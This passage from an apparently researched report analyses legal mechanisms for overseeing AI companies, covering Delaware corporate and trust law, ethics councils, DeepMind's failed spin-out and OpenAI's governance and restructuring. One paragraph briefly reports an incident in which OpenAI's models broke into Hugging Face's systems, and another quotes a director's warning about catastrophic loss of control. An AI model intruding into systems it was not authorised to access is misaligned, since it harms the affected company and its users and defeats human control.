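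Although this panel owned nothing, it had stronger legal support than any of the councils described above. If OpenAI had stopped paying without the panel's agreement, Microsoft could have proved in court the amount it had lost. Microsoft also had a strong reason to sue, because the two companies wanted opposite answers from the panel and each had an interest in holding the other to the verdict. With a safety panel, however, both companies may want the same answer, which is permission to release.

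That protection lasted only as long as the companies disagreed. On February 27, 2026, a joint statement by OpenAI and Microsoft (2026) left the October terms in place. Two months later, Microsoft (2026) announced an amended agreement. OpenAI's payments now run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 and is no longer exclusive.

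Willison concluded that the AGI clause no longer had any effect. That is very likely right about the payments. The companies did not announce what would happen to Microsoft's rights to research methods, so the panel may still have a small role there. But six months after creating the panel, the companies had removed its main purpose without needing anyone else's consent.

### How far a Delaware company can bind itself

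Even when a plaintiff has standing and asks for the right remedy, a court might refuse to enforce the promise because the company had no power to make it. Section 141(a) reserves management to the board unless the statute or the certificate provides otherwise. Ordinary contracts often restrict a board, as when a bank loan forbids a company to take on more debt. The legal problem arises when a contract transfers part of the job of governing the company.

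The leading case concerns Moelis & Company, the investment bank whose promises about committee seats came up earlier. In 2014, shortly before the bank went public, it also promised its founder, Ken Moelis, that it would get his approval before making 18 categories of decisions. A pension fund that owned shares challenged the agreement in 2023.

In February 2024 Vice Chancellor Laster applied a two-step test. A judge first considers whether the contract is a commercial bargain or an internal governance arrangement. If it is a governance arrangement, the judge then considers whether it substantially limits the directors' freedom to use their own judgment in managing the company. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* (2026) explains that the founder's approval rights failed because they covered so much of what a board does, though they would have been valid in the certificate of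 incorporation.

By this test, an AI company could probably hire a laboratory to examine one model and promise not to release it before the tests were finished, because that is close to a normal purchase of services. A permanent right for an ethics council to veto any release looks much more like internal governance, especially at a company whose main business is releasing models. An advisory role does not raise this problem, because the directors can reject the advice.

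Many companies had agreements like Ken Moelis's, and the legislature passed section 122(18) to protect those agreements. The law took effect on August 1, 2024, according to DLA Piper (2026). Despite section 141(a), it allows a company to contract with "current or prospective stockholders", in their capacity as stockholders, in return for whatever minimum the board considers adequate. In such a contract, the company can agree not to take certain actions, or to take them only with the consent of a named person or body.

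The new freedom is subject to a proviso, in the text reproduced by Deal Lawyers, that the company cannot be held to a term that contradicts its certificate. Baker Donelson's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision* adds that the term must be one that the certificate itself could lawfully contain. A contract therefore cannot do anything that Delaware law forbids altogether.

On January 20, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's judgment in an opinion by Justice Gary Traynor (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*, 2026). The court relied on *laches*, a rule against plaintiffs who wait too long to sue. The fund had sued almost ten years after the bank and its founder signed the agreement. The court did not decide whether the terms were valid (Debevoise, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s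 Ruling in Moelis*, 2026). Section 122(18) did not apply to the case, because the legislature had exempted lawsuits already under way.

The court could apply laches because it classed the terms as *voidable*, not *void*. A void term never has legal effect, however late the challenge, while a voidable term stands unless someone with the right to challenge it does so in time. The court also rejected the argument that the claim was still timely because the agreement did new harm for as long as it stayed in force.

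The Supreme Court reversed Laster's judgment but did not reject his reading of section 141(a), so another judge could adopt it. An oversight contract that goes too far is therefore most vulnerable in its early years. It becomes safer if nobody sues, although a stockholder might still challenge a particular use of the veto later.

### An outside body without stock

An advisory council normally owns no shares. If a company signs a contract directly with the council, section 122(18) probably doesn't protect the agreement, because the council is not a stockholder. The council would have to defend a veto under section 141(a), where Laster's reasoning favors the company.

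The council could solve this by acquiring a share. Section 122(18) sets no minimum holding, although a court might doubt that the holder of a token share was really contracting as a stockholder. The council would also need some legal existence of its own to own a share.

Alternatively, a sympathetic stockholder can sign the contract and have the company promise to obtain the council's consent. OpenAI's safety committee has its approval right under a contract that works roughly like this, with a committee of the nonprofit in place of an outside council. The weakness of this arrangement is that the stockholder could agree to amend the contract without the council. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires OpenAI to send any material amendment of its contract to the attorney general, who can at least see what has changed.

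The most secure solution is to use the exception in section 141(a) and put the council's powers in the certificate. The members would then take on the duties that go with those powers. A clause might forbid the company to release any model above a stated capability threshold without the council's written approval. Such a clause could rely on section 102(d) of the same law, which lets a certificate make its terms depend on a decision by an outside person or body.

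Such a clause would need more detail than a press release. It would have to specify how the council fills vacancies and how long it has to decide, because an empty or slow council could otherwise block every release. It should also give the council an express right to sue. A certificate operates as a contract between a company and its stockholders, so a stockholder could ask a court to enforce the clause, but it is uncertain whether an outside council could without that right. Council members would probably also want insurance, because people who exercise a board's powers may face the same lawsuits as directors.

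No leading AI company seems to have given an outside council a veto in this way. OpenAI has used the same exception in section 141(a) for a narrower purpose, to limit what directors may consider while leaving the decision to them. Under the memorandum, the company's certificate must require directors to consider only the mission, and not the financial interests of stockholders, when they decide on safety and security. Not For Private Gain calls this concession crucial.

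### Are these bodies only for show?

Critics use the term *ethics washing* for adopting ethical principles or councils for good publicity and then carrying on as before. They can point to several cases. Google ended its council before the first meeting, DeepMind's panel disappeared in a reorganization, and Axon announced its school drones without consulting its board.

A body without legal power can still change what a company does if it can publish its views. In 2019, advice from Axon's ethics board kept facial recognition off the company's body cameras. A public resignation can have a larger effect, because journalists will report it and employees may side with the person who left. But each member can resign only once, and the threat of resigning works only on a company that cares about its reputation.

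These bodies can also start work quickly. DeepMind appointed its reviewers five months after it launched its health division, and Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint review process in 2021, well before any law required one. A company that spent a year negotiating a certificate clause with its investors might release several models before its oversight body began work.

Schuett and colleagues suggest that an ethics board could also be a trusted contact for employees who see something dangerous and fear losing their jobs if they report it to a manager. The board would need little legal power for this, and confidentiality would be less of an obstacle than with a journalist because the board is part of the company or has a contract with it. They also warn that when such a board helps to assess risks, other teams may assess them less carefully because they expect the board to catch mistakes.

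How much a body created this way can do depends on the contract its members sign. A broad confidentiality clause could stop them from publishing anything or explaining why they resigned. A better contract would let them publish without the company's approval, except for trade secrets and information that would be dangerous to release. It could also require the company to give 90 days' notice before closing the body, and let members publish a final report in that time. These terms do a company very little harm unless it plans to ignore the advice, so refusing them is a fairly good sign that the body is for show.

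## Separately incorporated entities

An advisory council that exists only through contracts depends on the people who signed them. Suppose an AI company promises five scientists access to its safety tests, each under a separate contract. If all five resign, nobody is left who can demand the results. If the company instead makes the promise to a separate corporation run by the scientists, the corporation can keep the right of access after they leave.

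A separately incorporated entity has *legal personality*, which means the law treats it as a person distinct from whoever runs it. It can own shares, hold money, employ staff, sign contracts and sue. It keeps its rights and its money when the members of its board change. It also normally pays its own debts, so its directors don't have to pay with their own money when it loses a lawsuit.

Separate incorporation does not give an entity any power over the AI company. That power has to come from a contract with the company or from shares with special rights. For example, former employees could incorporate a nonprofit, raise $50 million and hire 40 engineers to check the company's models. The nonprofit could test whatever the company sells to the public, but it would have no more right than a newspaper to see an unreleased model. If the company were worth $500 billion and the nonprofit spent the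 whole $50 million on ordinary shares, it would own 0.01% of the company.

### Choosing a vehicle

The choice of entity mainly affects who picks the board and who can close the entity down. The founding documents can often change the usual rules on both.

| Entity | Who controls its board | Who can wind it up |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit corporation (Delaware) | Its voting members, or the directors themselves if it has none | The board, together with any voting members |
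| Limited liability company, LLC (Delaware) | Whoever the LLC agreement names, usually the owners | Owners with more than two-thirds of the interest in profits |
| Company limited by guarantee (Britain) | Its members, by a simple majority | Its members, by a 75% vote |
| Industrial foundation (Denmark) | Usually the board, which chooses its own successors | The board, but only with the state's approval |

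A nonprofit corporation has no owners who can take its profits. If it has no voting members, its directors can stay as long as they like and choose their successors. They can also vote to dissolve it, but a charity's remaining assets must go to charitable purposes.

An LLC is the most flexible legal form, since its owners can write almost any rule into their agreement. They can usually rewrite the agreement too, so an LLC owned by the AI company gives overseers little protection. Meta's Oversight Board deals with this by having a trust own its LLC. Anthropic's founders also use an LLC, but to hold their own voting share.

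A British company limited by guarantee has members instead of shareholders. Each member promises to pay a small sum, often £1, if the company fails. The members can dismiss the directors, so the independence of an oversight body set up this way depends on who its members are. If the AI company is the only member, it controls the body, but if the overseers are the only members, they are accountable only to each other.

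An industrial foundation is a foundation that owns a business. The form is common in northern Europe, where foundations control the drug company Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. A Danish foundation has no owners or members, and its founder cannot take back what they gave it. American tax law makes the arrangement harder to copy because a private foundation generally cannot keep more than 20% of a company's voting stock. The limit does not apply to public charities such as OpenAI's nonprofit.

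### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google

DeepMind's founders found it hard to get a separate structure after selling the company. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. The founders had insisted that Google keep their technology out of military use and set up an ethics board to oversee it. In 2019 Hal Hodson reported in The Economist's magazine *1843* that the two sides had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which would give the ethics board control of any AGI that DeepMind built.

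Google never published the names of the board's members. According to Parmy Olson's book *Supremacy* (2024), the board met in 2015 at the headquarters of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Musk helped found OpenAI a few months later, which probably made Google less willing to invite outsiders again.

The founders then tried to change DeepMind's legal form. At a staff retreat in Scotland in 2017, they announced a plan to separate from Google, Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal in 2021. They argued that a single corporation should not control such powerful technology. One idea was to make DeepMind a company limited by guarantee. Google would have held no shares in it but would have kept funding the research.

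In April 2021 DeepMind's leaders told staff that the talks had ended without a deal. A council made up mostly of Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work.

Google owned all of DeepMind's shares, so any change needed Google's consent. DeepMind also could not afford to leave. It lost £477 million in 2019, and that year Google wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. The founders could threaten to resign, but Google would keep the company.

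DeepMind's founders had the most bargaining power in 2014, before they sold the company to Google. They could have demanded that an independent nonprofit hold a special share in DeepMind, with the right to appoint its directors. Google might have paid less or walked away. But if it had accepted those terms, it could not have abandoned them later without the nonprofit's agreement.

### OpenAI before November 2023

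OpenAI's founders put the nonprofit in charge from the beginning. In December 2015 they registered OpenAI, Inc. in Delaware as a non-stock corporation, according to the certificate of incorporation reproduced in OpenAI (2017). It had no shares, so an investor could not take it over by buying them, and its directors chose their own successors.

By 2019 the nonprofit needed more money than donors would give, so it created a for-profit subsidiary. Investors could earn profits up to a cap, at first 100 times their investment, and the nonprofit had a claim on profits above the cap. Investors did not get a vote on who governed the company.

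The subsidiary's operating agreement put OpenAI's mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, ahead of profit. An LLC agreement can do this because Delaware law lets it change the duties managers would otherwise owe investors. Not For Private Gain later pointed out that the mission has weaker protection in an ordinary PBC, whose directors must balance it against other interests.

### The dismissal that did not last

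In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had six directors. On November 17, four of them (Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley) dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as board chair, and he resigned from the company the same day. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no vote on these decisions.

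Over the weekend the directors lost control of the company, though not of the nonprofit. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Many also stood to lose money, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Late on November 21, the directors agreed to bring Altman back.

Nobody outside the board had the legal power to remove the four directors. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left as part of the deal, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined. The law firm WilmerHale then investigated the dismissal for the new board and concluded that the old directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to dismiss him. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, after the investigation.

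The episode shows that a self-perpetuating board is safe only as long as its members refuse to leave. It does not show that a nonprofit can never control a company whose staff and investors want to make money, because these directors also weakened their own position. They never gave a full public explanation, so employees had little reason to take their side, and they had not lined up a permanent successor. A board with its own staff and a detailed written case might have lasted longer, though the company's employees could still have left within days.

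### The October 2025 restructuring

Investors kept pressing for a conventional company. Those who put $6.6 billion into OpenAI in October 2024 could ask for their money back if it did not restructure within two years. That December, OpenAI proposed a PBC that would run the business and a nonprofit that would fund health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) describes the nonprofit in this plan as having no more control than any minority stockholder.

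The attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, had already opened a review in October 2024. In January 2025 California's attorney general asked how the company planned to move assets out of its charity, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025). In April a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned him to protect those assets.

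On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. But ten days later, in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI's lawyers accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable mission. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the new plan partly to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general.

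They spent the next months negotiating the details. Delaware hired its own lawyers and, as financial adviser, Moelis & Company, the bank at the center of the dispute over stockholder agreements. On October 28, 2025, both offices let the restructuring go ahead. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

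### How the Foundation's special shares work

The Foundation controls the company through a special class of stock, called Class N, and not through its 26% stake. Class N carries the sole right to appoint the company's directors and a right to remove them. Because the Foundation fills every seat, the company cannot weaken the Foundation's control by enlarging the board.

The California Attorney General's memorandum with OpenAI lists further decisions that need the Foundation's written approval. The company must get this approval before it changes its mission, sells itself or a material part of its assets, or issues more Class N stock. It also needs approval to create new shares that vote on directors, with limited exceptions, and to amend its certificate or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the Class N holder.

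The other stockholders can interfere only by joining in a two-thirds vote to remove directors, and they cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. *Not For Private Gain* warns that investors could use this vote against directors who care too much about the mission.

Such a vote would be hard to win with the shareholdings of October 2025. If each share has one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against the removal, about nine-tenths of the other 74% would have to support it. The removal would fail without Microsoft's support, and if it succeeded, the Foundation would choose the replacements. But this protection will shrink as the company issues new shares. If the Foundation's stake fell to 15%, a little under four-fifths of the other votes would be enough for removal.

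O'Brien (2026) reported that OpenAI confidentially filed in June 2026 for a public share offering. An offering would not cancel the Class N rights, since the company needs the Foundation's consent to reduce them. But under the memorandum, the Foundation's board can give up the stock at its sole discretion.

### One group of people, two boards

The main doubt about the Foundation is whether its directors would ever use these powers against the company. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website by critics of OpenAI, lists 11 Foundation directors in October 2026, nine of whom also sit on the company's board. The other two, Kolter and Christiano, are members of the safety committee.

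California's terms required a second director of this kind within a year, and the OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano about six weeks before the deadline. Two months before that appointment, the Foundation had added two bankers, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards. Their companies are prominent customers that OpenAI features on its website, according to Not For Private Gain.

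Some directors have other financial ties to the business. Citing evidence from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, *OpenAI Report Card* lists a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held personal stakes. D'Angelo sat on the safety committee. A stake in a supplier gives a director a personal reason to want the company to keep buying computing power, though it does not prove misconduct.

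The Foundation has a similar conflict, because most of its wealth is OpenAI stock. Its holdings in the company were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). If delaying a model cut the company's value by 1%, the Foundation would lose about $1.7 billion on paper, roughly 40 times the $41 million it gave in grants in 2025.

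The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the company's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards speed when the public might need caution. The 15-year horizon could also encourage caution, since a disaster before then might destroy the company's value. Still, giving an overseer votes but no financial stake would avoid this uncertainty about its incentives.

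The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026 and still had no chief executive by September. This thin staffing is harder to excuse because the company must supply, without charge, the staff and services that the Foundation reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation could therefore ask for a team of engineers to support the safety committee, and the company would have little ground to refuse.

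Not For Private Gain reports that Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the Foundation at Musk's trial as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". If most directors share that view, the Foundation will probably not look for reasons to overrule the company.

Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen went further in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), calling the nonprofit's control "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. Kolter's later testimony that his committee had formally requested two delays weakens that claim, and Christiano's appointment weakens it a little more. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there was a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI "in the very near term", and that neither OpenAI nor its competitors were on track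 to reduce it to an acceptable level. But two directors out of eleven cannot appoint or dismiss anyone on their own.

### The attorney general as enforcer

If the directors of an ordinary company neglect their duties, stockholders can sue. A charity has no stockholders, and its beneficiaries are too numerous and vaguely defined to enforce the directors' duties themselves, so the law gives that role to a public official, usually the state attorney general. OpenAI's mission gives it an unusually large group of beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice describes the state's attorney general as the representative of "all of humanity".

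California also has authority because its charity law covers nonprofits from other states that operate or hold assets there. Either attorney general can investigate the Foundation, demand its records and sue its directors for breaching their duties. A court can then block a transaction or, in a serious case, remove directors. The threat of court action can be enough, as in the 2025 negotiations, when OpenAI abandoned its plan to end the nonprofit's control without either office having to sue.

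The memorandum gives California additional oversight powers. The Foundation must send 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or any material cut in the Class N rights. The attorney general can hire experts to review the proposal at the Foundation's expense. Members of the Foundation's board must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior company managers every quarter. Either side can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither can end the agreement alone.

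If the Foundation's directors decide to give up the right to appoint the company's board, they notify California and wait 21 days. The attorney general cannot veto the decision himself, so if he objects, he has to persuade a judge that it would breach the memorandum or the directors' duties. If he does nothing, the change can go through.

The attorney general also cannot appoint the company's directors or test its models, and a court will not overturn a Foundation decision merely because he would have decided differently. Not For Private Gain argues that he could, in principle, intervene if the safety committee let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons. But he would have to prove that motive, and the committee could probably point to a technical report that favored release.

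The attorney general also decides whether to sue, and a member of the public cannot force him to. Both attorneys general are elected, so a successor may care less about OpenAI or need its support. The memorandum also requires OpenAI Group to publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, which could help outsiders press an attorney general to act. The company had not published one by September 2026.

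In September 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes a POLITICO report, notes his interest in whether AI companies obey consumer protection, data security and privacy laws. Those laws apply to any company, with or without a nonprofit. Although OpenAI's charity is in other states, Alabama is investigating the same incident under its consumer protection law, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*. Consumer law can lead to penalties and court orders about the company's conduct. Charity law also lets an official challenge how the Foundation's directors use their power over the company.

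### Musk's lawsuit

A donor can occasionally sue a charity by arguing that the gift created a charitable trust, which required the charity to use the money for an agreed purpose. Musk, who helped start and fund OpenAI, made this argument against Altman, Brockman and the company in 2024. He asked the court to direct $150 billion to a charitable trust and undo OpenAI's for-profit structure.

The trial lasted three weeks. On May 18, 2026, the jury took two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued after the three-year time limit, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal (The Decoder, 2026).

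The court never decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise to its donors, so the case is little help in judging how strong such a claim would be if someone brought it in time. It does suggest that a donor who sees a charity drifting from its purpose should not wait for the final restructuring before suing.

### How foundation-owned companies perform

OpenAI's structure is new, but foundations have owned large European companies for more than a century. In *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (1996), Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, compared Denmark's 300 largest companies using data from 1982 to 1992. Those owned by foundations performed no worse than the others. This was surprising because economists would expect a company to waste money if nobody at the top could profit from running it well.

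*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared Danish foundation-owned companies with Danish companies that had other kinds of owners. The foundations kept their shares for longer, and their companies borrowed less, replaced managers less often and survived longer. Advocates of foundation ownership often cite Danish figures that give foundation-owned companies about a 60% chance of surviving 40 years, compared with 10% for others.

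The gap is too large to attribute entirely to foundation ownership. Founders usually give a foundation a business that has already succeeded, while the comparison group may contain many young companies that were likely to fail anyway. Researchers can match companies by size and industry, but they cannot easily match the founder's reasons for choosing a foundation. Some of the difference is probably real, since low debt and barriers to a sale make a company less likely to go bankrupt or be acquired.

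A study by Henry Hansmann and Thomsen of about 110 Danish foundation-owned companies from 2003 to 2008 is more relevant to OpenAI. They measured what they called *managerial distance*, roughly how separate the people running the foundation were from the people running the company. Companies with more distance made better returns, possibly because a separate foundation board judges managers more objectively. OpenAI has very little distance, since nine directors sit on both boards.

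These studies measured profits, survival and stability, but an AI company could survive for a long time and still be reckless. They did not examine whether a foundation would stop its company from selling a profitable but dangerous product, which is the main job of an oversight body at an AI company.

Funding and supervision also differ. A Danish brewer can fund its growth from its own earnings for decades, while AI companies raise tens of billions of dollars in a single round from investors who want influence in return. A public authority routinely supervises all Danish foundations, whereas two attorneys general supervise OpenAI's Foundation and worked out much of that supervision in one negotiation.

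Foundations can be forceful owners. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 28% of the shares in the drug maker Novo Nordisk, close to the OpenAI Foundation's original stake, but 77% of the votes. The foundation wanted faster change at the company, which was losing ground to a competitor, and in October 2025 it disagreed with the company's board about how many new directors were needed. The chairman and six other directors announced that they would leave, and the foundation's own chairman, Lars Rebien Sørensen, took over the company's board the next month. Because Sørensen now chaired both boards, the foundation's use of its power left it less separate from the company.

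## Purpose trusts in Delaware law

A nonprofit can hold a special share in an AI company, but its directors can often give up the share, as the OpenAI Foundation's board can with its Class N stock. A trust can hold the same share on terms that its trustees cannot change. Delaware law lets whoever writes the trust set nearly all of those terms, so two trusts with the same name can differ greatly in strength.

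### How a trust works

Suppose a grandmother wants to pay for her grandson's education but doesn't want him to control the money at 16. She transfers $100,000 to her sister, who agrees to invest it and spend it only on school fees. The grandmother is the settlor, the sister is the trustee, the grandson is the beneficiary and the $100,000 is the trust property. The trust agreement is the document that sets out what the sister may do.

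The sister legally owns the money, but she owes the grandson fiduciary duties and must follow the agreement. If she buys herself a car with the money, he can sue, and a court can replace her and make her repay it. The grandmother has given the money away and cannot demand it back unless the agreement lets her.

An ordinary trust, unlike a corporation, is not a legal person, so the trustee owns the property, signs the contracts and goes to court. If the property is a special share in an AI company, the trustee casts the share's votes and can sue the company for ignoring them.

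### Why courts wanted a beneficiary

A court normally learns that a trustee has misbehaved when a beneficiary complains. If a grandmother left money in trust "to promote good manners" and her sister, as trustee, spent it on a car, nobody would have a personal claim.

The *beneficiary principle* comes from the English case *Morice v Bishop of Durham* (1804). Ann Cracherode had left the rest of her estate to the bishop to spend on "objects of benevolence and liberality" of his choice, and her relatives challenged the gift. The bishop did not want the money for himself and nobody accused him of dishonesty, but Sir William Grant held the trust invalid because there had to be "somebody, in whose favour the Court can decree performance". Lord Eldon upheld the decision in 1805, and the relatives took the money.

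Charitable trusts were the main exception, because the attorney general could sue on the public's behalf to enforce them. Cracherode's gift did not qualify as charitable, because its terms would have allowed the bishop to give the money to a rich friend.

Judges also tolerated a few small trusts for graves, animals and the saying of masses. Thomas, Duda and Maurer call these *honorary trusts* in *Independence With a Purpose*. A court would let the trustee carry out the purpose but would not force the trustee to do so. Such a trust is little use for an oversight body, because the trustees could stop work whenever the company gave them enough incentive.

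American states loosened their limits on purpose trusts slightly with the Uniform Trust Code, a model law published in 2000 that 35 states had adopted in some form by the time Thomas and colleagues wrote. Its section 409 allows trusts for noncharitable purposes and lets the settlor or a court appoint someone to enforce them. Minnesota's version, the Minnesota Legislature's *Noncharitable Trust Without Ascertainable Beneficiary*, limits enforcement to 21 years. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Noncharitable trust without ascertainable beneficiary*, the trust then ends, and its property goes where the trust document directs or, failing that, back to the settlor if still alive.

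An AI company that created a trust under these rules in 2026 would lose its overseer in 2047. The Oregon State Bar (2025) describes section 409 as a problem for *steward-ownership*, in which the people who make a company's decisions don't profit directly from them. Oregon passed its own law for such trusts in 2019.

The model law's official commentary also rules out frivolous or capricious purposes. Thomas and colleagues warn that a court could use this test to reject a sensible purpose merely because the settlor had put too much money into the trust.

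### What section 3556 allows

Delaware enacted section 3556 of title 12 of its code, *Decedents' Estates and Fiduciary Relations*, in 2008. The current text permits a trust for any declared purpose that is "not impossible of attainment", with or without a beneficiary. *Delaware Trust Act 2025 Legislative Update* (2025), from the Delaware law firm Morris Nichols, mentions trusts that maintain gun collections and cryogenically preserved people, and reports growing use of purpose trusts to look after businesses.

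A lawful purpose can still be too vague to be much use. For example, a judge could hardly tell whether trustees had failed "to benefit humanity". The judge could easily tell whether they had broken a specific rule, such as a ban on electing directors with certain financial interests.

The section sets no time limit, and in 1995 Delaware abolished its general limit on how long a trust can hold personal property, including shares. A purpose trust that owns a special share can therefore last as long as the share does.

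The trust agreement can name an *enforcer*, a person who can sue the trustees. If it names nobody, or the last enforcer can no longer serve, the Court of Chancery can appoint one. Anyone with an interest in the purpose beyond that of the general public can ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer, unless the agreement provides otherwise. The statute does not define that interest. An employee on an AI company's safety team might have it, but an ordinary user of the company's chatbot probably would not. The settlor can also sue to enforce the trust, under section 3303 of the Delaware Code's *Chapter 33. Administrative Provisions*.

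The Delaware General Assembly added the word "enforcer" to the statute in *An Act to Amend Title 12 and Title 13*, which the governor signed in August 2025. The act also covers older trusts. It lets an agreement give one person *exclusive standing*, so that nobody else can enforce the trust. Section 3556 does not stop a company from giving itself that right.

People who receive money from a purpose trust do not gain a beneficiary's rights just because they were paid. For example, a scientist whose salary comes from an oversight trust cannot sue its trustees on that basis alone. In a 2022 dispute over another kind of trust, Vice Chancellor Glasscock of the Court of Chancery similarly ruled that a contractual right to payments did not make someone a beneficiary who could petition to remove a trust adviser.

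A court's powers over the trustees depend heavily on the trust agreement. The agreement can excuse them from liability for careless and even reckless decisions, but not for *wilful misconduct*, which the Delaware Code defines as malicious conduct or conduct designed to defraud or gain an unconscionable advantage. A court can always remove a trustee for wilful misconduct. According to Morris Nichols, if the agreement leaves a decision to the trustees' discretion, a court will normally step in only if they acted dishonestly or from an improper motive. A court would therefore rarely step in just because the trustees chose a weak director.

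Under section 3541 of the Delaware Code's *Chapter 35. Trusts*, a court can change a trust's purpose only if the purpose has become unlawful or the trust would no longer serve any purpose. An AI company could not get a court to do this merely because safety had become expensive. If either condition is met, then unless the agreement directs otherwise, the court must use the property in a way that fits the settlor's original aims and cannot simply return it to the settlor.

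### Two other kinds of trust

A charitable trust must serve a purpose that the law accepts as charitable, such as education or religion. It can last indefinitely and may qualify for tax exemption, but the attorney general oversees it. Section 3556 gives the attorney general no role in overseeing purpose trusts, so a company that uses one avoids supervision by an official who acts for the public.

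A Delaware *statutory trust* is a business entity that is more like a company than a family trust. Its organizers file a certificate with the state, and it can then sue and be sued in its own name. Investment funds often use the form, with investors as *beneficial owners* who share the profits.

| | Charitable trust | Purpose trust under section 3556 | Statutory trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual aim | A recognized public benefit | Any lawful purpose that is possible to achieve | Business or investment |
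| Main enforcer | The attorney general | An enforcer whom the agreement or a court appoints | The beneficial owners |
| Separate legal person | Normally no | Normally no | Yes, unless its founding documents provide otherwise |

An oversight trust would have difficulty qualifying as charitable if its purpose included a company's commercial success. Thomas and colleagues give a similar reason for Meta's choice of a purpose trust, since reviewing a company's decisions about online posts is not a traditional charitable activity.

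### What the trust agreement has to settle

The trust property determines what the trustees can do. If the agreement gives them only $10 million, they can hire experts but cannot stop a product launch. If it gives them only a special share, they can elect directors but may have no money for a lawyer if the company disputes the election. An oversight trust needs the share and either its own money or a contract that obliges the company to pay its costs.

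The settlor normally chooses the first trustees, so the trustees' independence depends mostly on the trust agreement's rules for later ones. Letting trustees choose their own successors, as Schuett and colleagues advised for ethics boards, does little to protect that independence if the company can refuse to renew a trustee's term.

Vacancies are a particular problem for trusts without beneficiaries. Morris Nichols' *Delaware Trust Act 2026 Legislative Update* (2026) describes a July 2026 law that lets beneficiaries fill a vacant office if the trust agreement has no workable procedure, but a pure purpose trust has no beneficiaries to do this. Three trustees normally decide by majority, but if one leaves, the remaining two must agree. The agreement should therefore name a backup appointer and set a deadline for filling vacancies.

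Many Delaware trusts also have a *corporate trustee*, a bank or trust company with an office in the state. Having one helps establish that the trust is administered in Delaware, so that Delaware law governs its administration even if the other trustees live in California. The trust agreement can limit the corporate trustee to records, tax returns and similar tasks, and leave decisions about directors to people who know about AI.

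A settlor may also appoint a *protector*, who has whatever powers the agreement grants. These can include dismissing trustees without going to court, whereas an enforcer asks a judge to correct them. The power to dismiss is useful if a trustee stops attending meetings, but if the AI company's chief executive is the protector and has this power, the chief executive can dismiss trustees at will.

The enforcer of a purpose trust could be a university, a professional association or a retired judge. An enforcer owes fiduciary duties by default, though the trust agreement can remove those duties. A good agreement would give the enforcer a budget and access to the trustees' records, and provide for a successor.

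### How to undo an irrevocable trust

A trust is *revocable* if the settlor keeps the right to cancel it and take the property back. A company that keeps this right over its overseers gives up little control, so an oversight trust needs to be irrevocable. But other people may still have the power to amend an irrevocable trust.

Suppose an AI company creates an irrevocable trust and gives it a share that elects four of the company's seven directors. The trustees are three scientists. One clause of the trust agreement lets the holders of 80% of the company's common stock amend any other clause without the trustees' consent.

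Three years later the four directors delay a valuable model. Holders of 84% of the common stock respond by adding a sentence to the trust agreement that ends the trust in 30 days and gives its property to the company. The trust ends without the company revoking it, and section 3556 requires the trustees to distribute leftover property according to the trust's terms. They give the share to the company, which cancels it.

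The scientists could argue that the amendment destroyed the trust's purpose, which section 3541 forbids except by court order or through a special consent procedure. The stockholders would answer that they changed the trust's duration, not its purpose, using a power the settlor had given them. The stockholders would probably have the better argument, because Delaware's stated policy is to give "maximum effect" to trust agreements.

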